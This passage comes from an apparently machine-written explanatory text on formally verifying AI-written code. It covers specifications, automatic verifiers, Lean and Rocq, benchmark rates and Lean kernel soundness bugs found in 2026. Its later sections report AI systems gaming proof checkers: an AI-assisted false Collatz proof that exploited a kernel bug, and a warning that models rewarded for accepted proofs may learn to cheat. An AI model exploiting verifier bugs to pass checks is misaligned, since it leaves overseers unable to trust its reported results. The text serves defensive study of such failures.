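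Choosing specifications by how often they pass verification favours those that copy the code. One task was to count the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern that grows one ring at a time. Given the requirement and a correct program, GPT-5.5 defined the count ring by ring, as the requirement did, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. Given only the program, the model copied the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 from the code, and the proof succeeded immediately. Across all the correct programs, specifications written from the code alone passed most often (22.7%), and those written from the requirement and the function's signature passed least often (9.3%).

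As with tests, the remedy is to write the specification in a session that has never contained the code. That isn't enough if a later step can change the specification. Wang and colleagues had the models first work out the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement, then write the final specification with the program in view. The number of faithful specifications rose only from 676 to 680. Repeated repairs using the verifier's feedback raised the number to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the repairs.

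A stricter arrangement would freeze the precondition and postcondition before anyone sees the code, and let the AI system add only the hints that the verifier needs. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a proof may fail because of the code, the specification or the prover. A person should therefore approve any change to the frozen conditions.

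### An independent restatement and an expert reader

A second person, or an AI system in a fresh session, can write another specification from the requirement alone. A solver can then look for a case where the two specifications differ, as with the dialysis requirements. Suppose the second writer thought the hospital meant rounding to come before the cap. With w = 1, k = 5 and c = 1, the first specification requires a dose of 0 mg and the second a dose of 1 mg, so the hospital has to decide which it meant. Two AI sessions may misread the requirement in the same way, and the solver would then find no difference.

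*VerusEval* (2026) uses proofs in this way to compare AI-written Rust specifications with reference versions. The comparison works only if the reference is correct. Nair and colleagues found an incorrect reference specification in a published benchmark. It was meant to define the area of a triangle, but a misplaced bracket made the whole condition apply only when the base is zero. For a triangle with base 2 and height 3, whose area is 3, the reference allows an answer of 999.

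Another method is to give a fresh AI agent only the specification and ask it to rebuild the program. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) did this at Meta with ordinary-language specifications for 72 AI-written code changes. In one case, the developer's own summary didn't mention that the program must distinguish a failed read from a failed deletion. The agent working from that summary treated the two alike, and its program met only 3 of 12 conditions, while a program rebuilt from a fuller specification met all 12. The method treats the original program as correct, so it can't reveal a mistake that the specification has copied from it. A capable model may also fill a gap by guessing well, so for a vague dose specification, asking for the most harmful program that still satisfies it reveals more.

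The last check is for someone who knows the subject to read the specification. A pharmacist may not read Dafny, but she can read the three conditions in plain English beside a table of what they imply:

| Weight | Rate | Cap | The only dose allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg | 15 mg per kg | 398 mg | 395 mg |
| 13 kg | 7 mg per kg | 398 mg | 90 mg |
| 1 kg | 4 mg per kg | 398 mg | 0 mg |
| 0 kg | 15 mg per kg | 398 mg | 0 mg |

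She would probably object to the last two rows. A very small patient would get no drug, and a missing weight that the record stores as 0 would produce a dose of 0 mg with no warning. A solver could not have detected either problem, because the specification matches the requirement in both cases. The hospital might require a weight above 0 and send any product below 5 mg to a pharmacist. The revised specification would then need the same checks.

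## Proving code correct with automatic verifiers and proof assistants

After the pharmacist accepts the specification, the hospital still has to find out whether the AI system's code meets it for every patient. An automatic verifier searches for a proof, while a proof assistant checks one that a person or an AI system supplies. A model checker suits a design with several interacting parts, such as a ward computer that sends orders to infusion pumps. The examples below keep the original conditions on the dose d: it is a multiple of 5, it is at most m (the smaller of w × k and c), and m is less than d + 5.

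### How an automatic verifier reaches a verdict

An automatic verifier doesn't run the function. It follows each path through the code, treating w, k and c as unknowns, and writes a formula for what must hold at the end of the path. The AI system's function has two paths. When the product exceeds the cap, the function returns c, and m is also c. The verifier therefore has to show:

if w × k > c, then c is a multiple of 5, c ≤ c and c < c + 5

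The last two conditions are always true. To test the first, the verifier has the solver search for whole numbers w, k and c where w × k > c and c is not a multiple of 5. One solution is w = 40, k = 15 and c = 398, since 398 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 3. The verifier rejects the function and reports which postcondition failed and on which path.

On the other path, the function returns m minus its remainder after division by 5. The result is a multiple of 5, and because the remainder is between 0 and 4, it is at most m and more than m − 5. The solver therefore finds no counterexample on this path. The verifier accepts the correct version of the function because both of its paths end with this subtraction.

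The solver doesn't have to reason about multiplication in this proof, because every condition uses w × k as a whole and the solver can treat it as one unknown. It is harder to prove that a heavier patient never gets a smaller dose at the same rate and cap, because that proof depends on the fact that raising w never lowers w × k. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists such non-linear reasoning, along with complex proofs by induction, among the tasks that call for human guidance. A user can state the missing fact as a lemma, prove it separately and direct the verifier to use it.

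The result also depends on how the tool models integers. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so its proof would miss the negative dose on the infusion pump. Verus uses Rust's machine integers and would also require a proof that w × k fits. That proof would fail because the product for the 120 kg patient is too large for the pump. The hospital would have to change the code or add a precondition that limits the product.

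### Loops, time-outs and "unknown"

A loop can repeat any number of times, so the verifier can't follow its paths one by one. It needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every repetition. Suppose the pump's processor is slow at division, and an AI system writes the rounding step as a loop:

```
d := 0;
while d + 5 <= m
  invariant d % 5 == 0
  invariant d <= m
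{
  d := d + 5;
}
```

The verifier makes three checks. Before the loop, d is 0, which is a multiple of 5 and at most m, because the precondition rules out negative inputs. If the invariant holds and the loop runs again, d grows by 5, so it is still a multiple of 5, and the loop's test ensures that it is at most m. When the loop stops, that test has failed, so m < d + 5. Together with the invariant, this gives all three conditions on the dose. The verifier also checks that the loop ends, which it does because d gets closer to m on each pass.

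Without the line `invariant d % 5 == 0`, the verifier would reject this correct code. After the loop, it can use only the stated invariant and the fact that the loop condition is false, which together allow d = 1 with m = 3. The program can never reach that state, because d starts at 0 and increases in steps of 5. A counterexample that involves a loop may therefore come from a missing invariant instead of a bug. Running the code on the reported input is a quick way to tell which.

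Real programs need many such annotations. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust with Verus proofs. The median problem has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof, with 12 loop invariants. One program searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still under consideration. Its invariant requires everything to the left of that part to be smaller than the target and everything to the right to be at least as large as the target.

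A solver can also return "unknown" or run out of time. The verifier then rejects the program even though it has found no error. To find the problem, a user can check the postconditions one at a time or add an intermediate assertion. Successful proofs can be fragile too. Lean's developers, who have an interest in the comparison, wrote in slides that proofs of whole programs with the solver Z3 were too brittle because minor code edits could break them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, later started Lean partly to combine automation with interactive proof. A team that relies on a solver should stay on one version of it and rerun the verifier after every edit.

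### Exploring a design with a model checker

A model checker works on a description of a system's possible states and the steps between them. Suppose a ward computer orders a dose from a pump, which gives the dose and returns a confirmation. If no confirmation arrives, the computer sends the order again. A state records which messages are in transit and how many doses the pump has given. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible next step, including the loss of a message, and repeats this from each new state. In every state, it checks the rule that the patient has had at most one dose.

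The checker would soon find a violation. The pump gives the dose, the network loses the confirmation, the computer sends the order again, and the pump gives a second dose. The checker prints this sequence, which suggests numbering the orders and having the pump ignore repeats. Testers could easily miss the fault because it appears only when a message is lost at the wrong moment.

The number of states grows quickly. Ten devices with four states each have about a million combinations, and twenty have about a trillion. Users therefore often set bounds, such as two pumps and three repeated orders. A pass then covers the design only within those bounds, so the check would miss a fault that appears only on a fourth repeat. A pass also doesn't rule out mistakes that programmers make when turning the design into code.

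Checking every input within set bounds can also work for small functions. The ranges in the property-based test of the dose function allow 151 weights, 51 rates and 2,001 caps, or about 15.4 million combinations. At a million calls a second, a script could check the three conditions on all of them in about 15 seconds. The result would be as complete as a proof for those ranges, and nobody would have to write an invariant. A function that takes a list or text has far too many inputs for this method.

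### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is a piece of data, called a proof term, that the kernel can check against the statement. This short example proves part of the dose specification:

```
theorem at_most_m (m : Nat) : m - m % 5 ≤ m :=
  Nat.sub_le m (m % 5)
```

The first line states that, for every non-negative whole number m, rounding m down to a multiple of 5 never gives more than m. The second line is the proof term. It uses `Nat.sub_le`, a theorem from Lean's library which states that subtracting one such number from another never gives more than the starting number. Applied to m and m % 5, the theorem gives exactly the claim in the first line. The kernel confirms the match, much as a compiler checks a function's result against its declared type.

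Terms for longer proofs are too intricate to write by hand, so users write tactics, which are commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones. For the full dose specification, one tactic could split the claim into its three conditions and another could prove each by arithmetic. When no goals remain, the proof assistant passes the complete term to the kernel.

An AI system can write the tactics. AutoRocq, an agent that Tu and colleagues built for the proof assistant Rocq, looks at the current goal and either tries a tactic or searches the library for a useful theorem. On one obligation from a C program, 48 of its 59 tactics failed, but it finished the proof in under three minutes. The failed tactics did no harm because the kernel checks only the finished proof. Unless the kernel has a fault, it will reject a wrong proof however many times the agent tries.

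Failing to find a proof doesn't show that the code is wrong, since the claim may be true but hard to prove. The agent can then try to prove that the claim is false. For the faulty dose function, it would only have to show that the inputs (40, 15, 398) give a result that isn't a multiple of 5.

### The vericoding benchmark of 2025

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models could write both code and a proof that the code meets a given formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Many are the same problems translated from one language to another. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on a hard set about arithmetic with very large numbers, and saw the error messages after every failure.

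| Tool | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The first column contains the widely quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27%, which pool up to 45 attempts on most tasks. The second column is more relevant to a team using one model. The Lean rates exclude 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications. The nine models together solved 41.8% of those tasks.

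Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. Verus programs must deal with overflow and keep the mathematical numbers in specifications separate from the machine numbers in code. Verus is also newer than Dafny, with fewer examples for models to learn from. For Lean, they think the main cause was models' training, which covered mostly mathematical theorems rather than proofs about code. A person writing Lean also sees the proof state constantly, whereas the models saw it only after each of their five attempts.

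The order was the same on closely matched problems. On tasks taken from Verina, a set of 189 small programming problems in Lean, the nine models together solved 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean. Poor translation still weakens the comparison. In a sample of successful outputs that the researchers inspected, about 9% had a specification that was too weak and another 15% had a poor translation.

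The rates were already rising in 2025. On an older Dafny benchmark that supplied both the code and the specification, Claude 3 Opus had the best result in June 2024, at 68%, and Claude Opus 4.1 later reached 89%.

### Verina and VeriContest in 2026

In the Stanford-led preprint *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues compared passing tests with proving correctness by giving successive Claude and OpenAI models the same 20 Verina tasks. The share of tasks on which the models' code passed the tests rose to nearly 100%, while the share on which they could complete a proof stayed in single digits, meaning at most one task. The models had to write proofs about the benchmark's code rather than their own, so a missing proof doesn't suggest that a model's program was wrong.

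On each of the 189 tasks, the models wrote code from the specification and then had up to 50 attempts at a proof. Claude Opus 4.6 proved 15.3% of its programs correct and GPT-5.1 proved 18.5%. Neither model disproved any program that had passed the tests. More than half of each model's programs passed but were neither proved nor disproved, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of the unproved programs were wrong. Each reply was limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), which may have been too few for long proofs.

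Agents that could use Lean's tools as they worked did much better on the same benchmark. In *P³ (2026)*, where models also received the specification and wrote both code and proof, Gemini 3 Pro solved 59.3% of the Verina tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8%. Planning the program and its proof together before writing either raised these rates to 72.0% and 74.6%. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, so its result can't be credited to the tools alone.

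VeriContest separates the steps from requirement to proof. GPT-5.5, the strongest of ten models, had these success rates on its first attempt:

| Given to the model | Written by the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement in English | Code | 97.51% |
| Requirement in English | Specification | 57.16% |
| Specification and code | Proof | 13.82% |
| Requirement in English | Specification, code and proof | 6.76% |

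The last figure is close to the product of the other three, about 7.7%, as expected if the steps failed roughly independently. Vempaty and colleagues report a slightly higher end-to-end rate for their system, 7.79% on the LeetCode part of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 5.51% on that part, but their system could repair its work, so the difference doesn't show that their system is better.

GPT-5.5 solved more problems when it repaired its proofs using Verus's error messages than when it made repeated independent attempts. Xie and colleagues tested both approaches on 200 of the problems. Ten independent attempts raised the success rate from 10.5% to 20.5%, while ten rounds of repair raised it from 14.5% to 48.5%.

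### Agents in Rocq

AutoRocq proved 30.9% of the lemmas that Tu and colleagues extracted from C programs, and 48.0% of purely mathematical lemmas. Lemmas from programs tend to carry many assumptions about ranges and paths. Most are irrelevant to the current proof step, so AutoRocq has to pick out the ones that matter.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports a far higher rate on harder material. It used Iris, a Rocq library for proving facts about programs whose threads share memory. Proving one lemma there can take an expert days. The researchers removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones. After each failed attempt, the agent received the line that failed, the error and the remaining goal. The software stopped any step that ran longer than 300 seconds and rejected attempts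 that skipped a proof or altered a lemma.

The agent proved every lemma, 79.2% of them on the first attempt, and never needed more than 28 of its 30 permitted retries. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

The agent had no network access, but Iris is public, and the model may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues respond that, apart from trivial cases, the new proofs differ from the old ones. The agent also proved all 72 lemmas they gave it that nobody had yet ported from Rocq to Lean, though remembering the Rocq versions could still have helped. More importantly, experts had already chosen every definition and broken the theory into manageable lemmas, so the experiment doesn't test whether an AI system could do that part.

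*Vero (2026)* suggests that writing multi-module code and proving it correct is still difficult for AI systems. The benchmark has 43 Lean projects, each with several modules, and the best system wrote complete code and proofs for 27 of them. The strongest agent met more than 80% of the individual specifications but often failed to find invariants that several modules could share. Vero largely leaves out protocols between concurrent processes, the kind of design a model checker handles.

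### Company results from October 2026

Two papers from October 2026 report near-perfect scores, and both come mainly from companies testing their own systems. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is by a team at Asymptotic, which sells verification of Rust code. Their tool translates the VeriContest programs and specifications from Rust into Lean, which turns the 1,007 problems in their version of the benchmark into 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. It was allowed unlimited private trials and up to 40 official checks per theorem, and 71% of the theorems passed on the first official check.

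The company also ran the benchmark's original task in Verus, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs had been public since May 2026, so the model may have seen them. No Lean proofs existed to copy, but the agents could consult worked examples and proofs they had already completed for other theorems. Serbanuta and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the results apply to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

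*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, mostly at AWS, 2026) describes a system that runs many copies of Claude Fable 5 in parallel, and reports that it "resolved" all 189 Verina tasks. Resolving a task means proving either that the code meets the specification or that it doesn't. According to figures the paper quotes from the company Harmonic, Harmonic's system resolved 183 tasks, 160 with proofs and 23 with disproofs. If those disproofs are right and the tasks haven't changed, nobody can prove more than 166 of the 189 programs correct. Another company, Logical Intelligence, has also reported a score of 100%.

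Ganguly and colleagues then generated new tasks about Rust programs translated into Lean. With 30 minutes per task, their system proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements, or 52.7%. AI wrote the statements, and some of the unproved ones may be false, so the rate could understate the ability of their system. It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which are closer to the specification a hospital would need.

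### Why these rates can't form one ranking

The experiments gave models different starting material, allowed different numbers of attempts and counted success differently:

| Experiment | Given | Written by the AI system | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, Lean | Specification | Code and proof | 5 per model, nine models | 27% |
| Amrollahi and colleagues, Verina | Specification | Code and proof | Up to 50 proofs | 15–19% |
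| *P³*, Verina | Specification | Code and proof | Agent with Lean tools | 59–75% |
| Ganguly and colleagues, Verina | Specification and code | Proof or disproof | One run, many agents | 100% |
| Xie and colleagues, VeriContest | Specification and code | Verus proof | 1 | 14% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, VeriContest | Specification and code | Lean proof | Up to 40 checks | 100% |

Rates on Verina alone range from 15% to 100%. The systems at those two extremes were given different tasks, so comparing only the percentages could wrongly suggest that one is six times as good as the other.

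Proving code correct can be harder when the code is supplied, because a model that writes its own code can choose a version that is simple to prove. A model that also writes the specification could choose a vacuous one, so an end-to-end score means little unless the benchmark grades the specification separately, as VeriContest does.

The rates are not a ranking of the tools either. The gap between Dafny and Lean in 2025 depended on the models and the five-attempt limit as well as the languages, and later agents have proved thousands of Lean theorems. For small functions with a good specification, finding the proof is probably no longer the main obstacle to using Lean. This is much less certain for large projects and newly written specifications.

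### Choosing between Dafny, Verus, Lean and Rocq

With proof-writing less of a constraint, the choice depends more on which program has to run and who needs to trust the result:

| Tool | Program that runs | Evidence left after a pass | Good reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Code that Dafny's compiler generates, for example in Python or Rust | Annotated source, which the solver must check again | New, self-contained functions |
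| Verus | The Rust source itself | Annotated source, which the solver must check again | Rust code where machine limits matter |
| Lean | Lean code, or Rust code with a Lean translation for the proof | A proof that a kernel can check again | Mathematical properties, or evidence for outsiders |
| Rocq | Often code in another language, with a model of it in Rocq | A proof that a kernel can check again | Concurrent code that can build on Iris |

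Dafny and Verus need the least proof-writing when the solver succeeds, because the user supplies only the specification, invariants and a few hints. Lean and Rocq can express almost any mathematics. According to the Lean developers' slides, for example, a privacy tool used at AWS relies on random-number code whose Lean proof needs Fourier analysis. Lean also has automation, modelled on SMT solvers, that produces proofs for the kernel to check. In preliminary results from the same slides, a Dafny-style verifier built on Lean ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

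A hospital regulator might want to check a proof without trusting the company that produced it. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas a Verus pass is a solver result that nobody can recheck outside Verus. Lean's developers list several independent kernels, written in different programming languages, that can check the same proof. Stored proofs still need maintenance, because small changes elsewhere can break those that depend on the order of goals or on automatically generated names. Kan and colleagues had a second agent rewrite such proofs.

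If the hospital already has Rust code, Verus can check it directly, but Xie and colleagues left out problems that needed decimal arithmetic or structures such as priority queues because Verus didn't support them well enough. Rust can also be translated into Lean, though Serbanuta and colleagues had to rewrite parts of 27 problems to do so, for instance replacing hash maps with simple lists. A mistake in translation would mean that the proof was about a different program. To check for this, the team ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases and found no disagreement with the Rust originals.

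The AI system wrote the dose function in Python, which none of the four tools checks directly. It would probably be simplest to have the system write the function in Dafny, where the solver should need no hints, and then compile it to Python with Dafny's compiler. The proof would cover only the Dafny version, so the hospital would still need to run its tests on the Python it deploys.

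## Checking what an accepted proof does and does not establish

Suppose a vendor's AI system rewrites the dose function in Lean and delivers it with a theorem that it always returns the right dose. Lean's kernel accepts the proof. The hospital can then be fairly sure that the theorem, as Lean interprets it, is true. Whether a patient gets the right dose depends on the rest of the trusted base too, and an accepted proof would not reveal any of these faults:

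| Layer | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Theorem statement and definitions | The file defines "correct dose" without the rounding step |
| Axioms and unfinished steps | A supporting theorem has a placeholder instead of a proof |
| Kernel | The kernel accepts a step that doesn't follow |
| Compiler and runtime | The compiled function returns a different number from its definition |
| Unverified code around the proved part | The ward's software passes in a weight in pounds |
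| Hardware and environment | A memory error changes a stored number |

The hospital should inspect the layers in this order, because a wrong statement makes all the later checks pointless.

### The statement, its definitions and its axioms

The theorem might be that `dose w k c = correctDose w k c` for all w, k and c. But `correctDose` is defined elsewhere in the file, and its definition may repeat the faulty function's mistake. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager from September 2026 about flawed AI proofs, recommends treating definitions with as much suspicion as new axioms. The hospital therefore has to trace every name in the theorem back through its definitions until it reaches a library it already trusts.

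Assumptions can also appear some way above the theorem. Rute (2025), in advice on a Lean forum about proofs of open problems, mentions contradictory assumptions placed there, which leave the theorem with no cases to cover, just as an impossible precondition does. He adds that such tricks had been rare so far.

Rechecking a proof doesn't help when people disagree about the statement it proves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lean accepted the proof, and so did checkers that community members had built, according to an interview with Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. Mathematicians still dispute whether the proof answers the original question. The checkers can't settle this dispute because they all checked the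 proof against the same formal statement.

Axioms are easier to inspect, because Lean can list them for any theorem. The Lean Language Reference explains that the check marks in Lean's editor appear even when a supporting theorem has an unfinished proof, but that the list of axioms shows when a proof is unfinished. Most Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms. Rute accepts that an extra axiom might stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but he thinks each addition makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

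### Kernel faults found in 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which had been open for nearly a century, is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof had no unfinished steps and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was invalid.

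De Moura traces the fault to a missing check in the kernel's handling of certain recursive data types, in an account that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the fault, because the software that reads source files performs the check that the kernel lacked. Kumar's file used a program that sent data directly to the kernel.

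Kumar had a commercial reason to publish the disproof. According to the wager, he used it to help launch his company, which uses Candle, a proof checker that itself has a correctness proof. Anyone who reviewed the file, including the model Claude, could see that it contained a cheat.

The Collatz fault was one of several that summer. Programmers call such a fault a soundness bug, because it lets the kernel accept a false theorem. These are the main fixes in the release notes of the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean:

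- Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), released on 22 July, fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks already existed.
- Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), released on 28 July, fixed the Collatz bug.
- Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, lists five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July.
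- Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), released on 14 September, closed three more routes to a false theorem. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three using the company's internal models. The fixes had already reached users on 21 August, in Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

The three bugs that Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input, so the September notes advise that they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for a team that only compiles its own code. But an AI system that is rewarded in training for every proof that Lean accepts may learn to exploit a bug without anyone asking it to. The Lean Language Reference therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones.

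People were searching Lean unusually hard in the summer when a cluster of bugs turned up, so the cluster doesn't show that Lean is less reliable than its rivals. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz affair, points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Rocq's developers keep a public list of the critical bugs in its past releases. Automatic verifiers rely on solvers that can also have soundness bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in an SMT solver that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

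### Why independent checkers help, and how two failed together

Lean's best-known independent kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, lean4lean, is written in Lean itself. Lean FRO (2026) runs a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, reasoning that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that no kernel would reveal alone.

Some of the bugs from 2026 show how much protection a second checker gives. All four of these affected the official kernel:

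| Bug in the official kernel | Result with nanoda | Result with lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on recursive data types (Collatz) | A week-old version accepted the disproof; the current one doesn't | Has the same bug |
| Earlier comparisons could change the result of a later one | Rejected the false proofs | Not reported |
| Wrong test for whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |
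| Overflow in the runtime's memory management | Not affected | Not reported |

The Collatz file passed both the official kernel and an older version of nanoda because each had a separate bug. The official kernel never inspected one part of the file, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted that same part. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's program was fixed a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that his AI model had seen the nanoda report.

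The third bug in the table is more worrying, because one false proof passed both the official kernel and nanoda without relying on an outdated version of either. Both programmers may have made the same mistake, as happened in the experiment with 27 versions of one program. Copying code creates the same risk. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for recursive data types is a port of the official kernel's.

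Even if two checkers' errors were independent, an AI system searching for a file that both accept would need to find only one such file. De Moura still concludes that independent checking works, because the Collatz disproof needed two distinct bugs, but users must keep both programs up to date.

For proofs from untrusted sources, the Lean Language Reference recommends comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a separate file. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the proof's code can do, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem matches the user's statement and replays the proof through the official kernel, an external checker or both. The user must still trust Lean's logic, the sandbox, comparator's code and the statement, and assume that no single bug affects all the checkers. When comparator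 used only the official kernel, the Collatz bug could get past it.

Experts disagree about whether a flawed proof that passes the checker could also survive human review. Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and contains a flaw experienced Lean users need at least 48 hours to find. Max expects this to happen because AI companies train models on Lean proofs, and such training often produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but he thinks reviewers would catch them because the exported data can't run code and reviewers can examine it in many ways. For example, writing the bad definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code immediately produces an error. He worries most about a small trick buried in an enormous proof.

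### The compiler, the runtime and the hardware

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows what can go wrong when a proof relies on compiled code for a calculation. A function that extracts part of a text gave one result under its logical definition and another when compiled. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to make Lean's editor mark a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked.

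The kernel was not at fault, and the trick was visible in the list of axioms. Since Lean 4.29, each calculation of this kind adds its own axiom, and in this case that axiom appeared beside the three standard ones. External checkers can't verify these calculations because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Lean's developers removed the last of the mismatch five days after Trail of Bits reported it.

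Bugs in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, can also compromise the official kernel, which runs on it. The last bug in the table above was in a counter that records how many places are using an object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and get a false theorem accepted. Lean4lean is written in Lean, so it uses the same runtime. Lean's developers also stopped supporting old versions of GMP, an arithmetic library, because bugs in them could produce wrong results in rare cases.

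Hardware is the last layer. Max mentions Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. The hospital is more likely to face an ordinary memory error. Rechecking the proof on a second computer guards against an error during the check, but not against one in the infusion pump that later runs the function.

### lean-zip: a proved library under attack

In early 2026, a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a compression library written in C, to Lean and proved that compressing data with the Lean version and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level and any data smaller than 1 GiB. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports that the work took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof.

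In *Lean*, a talk presenting the library, De Moura (2026) introduced this as proved "for every possible input", although the theorem on a later slide includes the size limit. Few users will reach that limit. More importantly, the theorem covers only data the library compressed itself, so it doesn't apply to a damaged or malicious file from elsewhere. It would also hold if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged, so by itself it doesn't establish that compression makes anything smaller.

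*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes an attempt to break the lean-zip library by fuzzing it. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and checks for crashes and other faults. Unlike a property-based test, it doesn't need a rule about the right answer.

The blog's author gave a Claude agent the library's Lean code and a set of fuzzing and memory-checking tools. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totalling 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 hostile files by hand. It found no memory faults in the library's own code, but found two bugs, one in Lean's runtime and one in lean-zip's archive parser.

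The clean result for the library's code is encouraging, but it doesn't directly test the theorem. Lean prevents many memory faults, such as reading outside an array, even in code with no proofs. The archive parser had no theorems, and the agent found no memory faults there either. The 105 million runs also don't give a failure rate by the 3/n rule, because a fuzzer's inputs don't resemble those in ordinary use.

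The runtime bug was a heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory it has reserved. When a program tried to allocate an array close to the largest possible size, the runtime added a few bytes for its own records, and the sum wrapped round to a small number. The runtime then reserved far too little memory and read a file into it. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that point. A compiled program with corrupted memory may no longer behave as the theorem describes, even though the bug doesn't make the theorem false.

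The parser bug allowed a denial of service, an attack that stops a program from working. The parser read the size of the compressed data from the archive's header and tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could therefore crash the program. The standard `unzip` program makes this comparison. No proof failed because nobody had stated or proved anything about how lean-zip should handle a header with false information.

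The two bugs are connected because the unchecked size from the header also let a hostile archive reach the fault in the runtime. A parser that rejected impossible sizes would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, although other Lean programs would still have needed the runtime fix. For the dose function, the equivalent of the parser is the code that reads weights and caps from the patient record.

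### Earlier studies of verified software

Yang, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern 15 years earlier in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared what the compiled programs did. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the right output. They found more than 325 bugs in widely used compilers. They also found bugs in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq, but only in parts that the proof didn't cover. The tests found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps, but many in the optimisation steps of the other compilers.

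Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, including IronFleet, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs through code review and testing. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were where the verified code interacted with the operating system, the network or stored files, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

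The researchers in both studies could count only the bugs they found, so the results don't establish that the verified parts were flawless. Still, they found many faults in the surrounding code and none in the proved parts, which is good evidence that the proofs worked and suggests that a team should focus its testing on the surrounding code. A proof can also be about the wrong thing. De Moura mentions that researchers used a tool built on Lean to find an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier verification of Rabia, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement.

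### Accepting a proof from an untrusted source

For the vendor's Lean version of the dose function, the hospital could proceed as follows:

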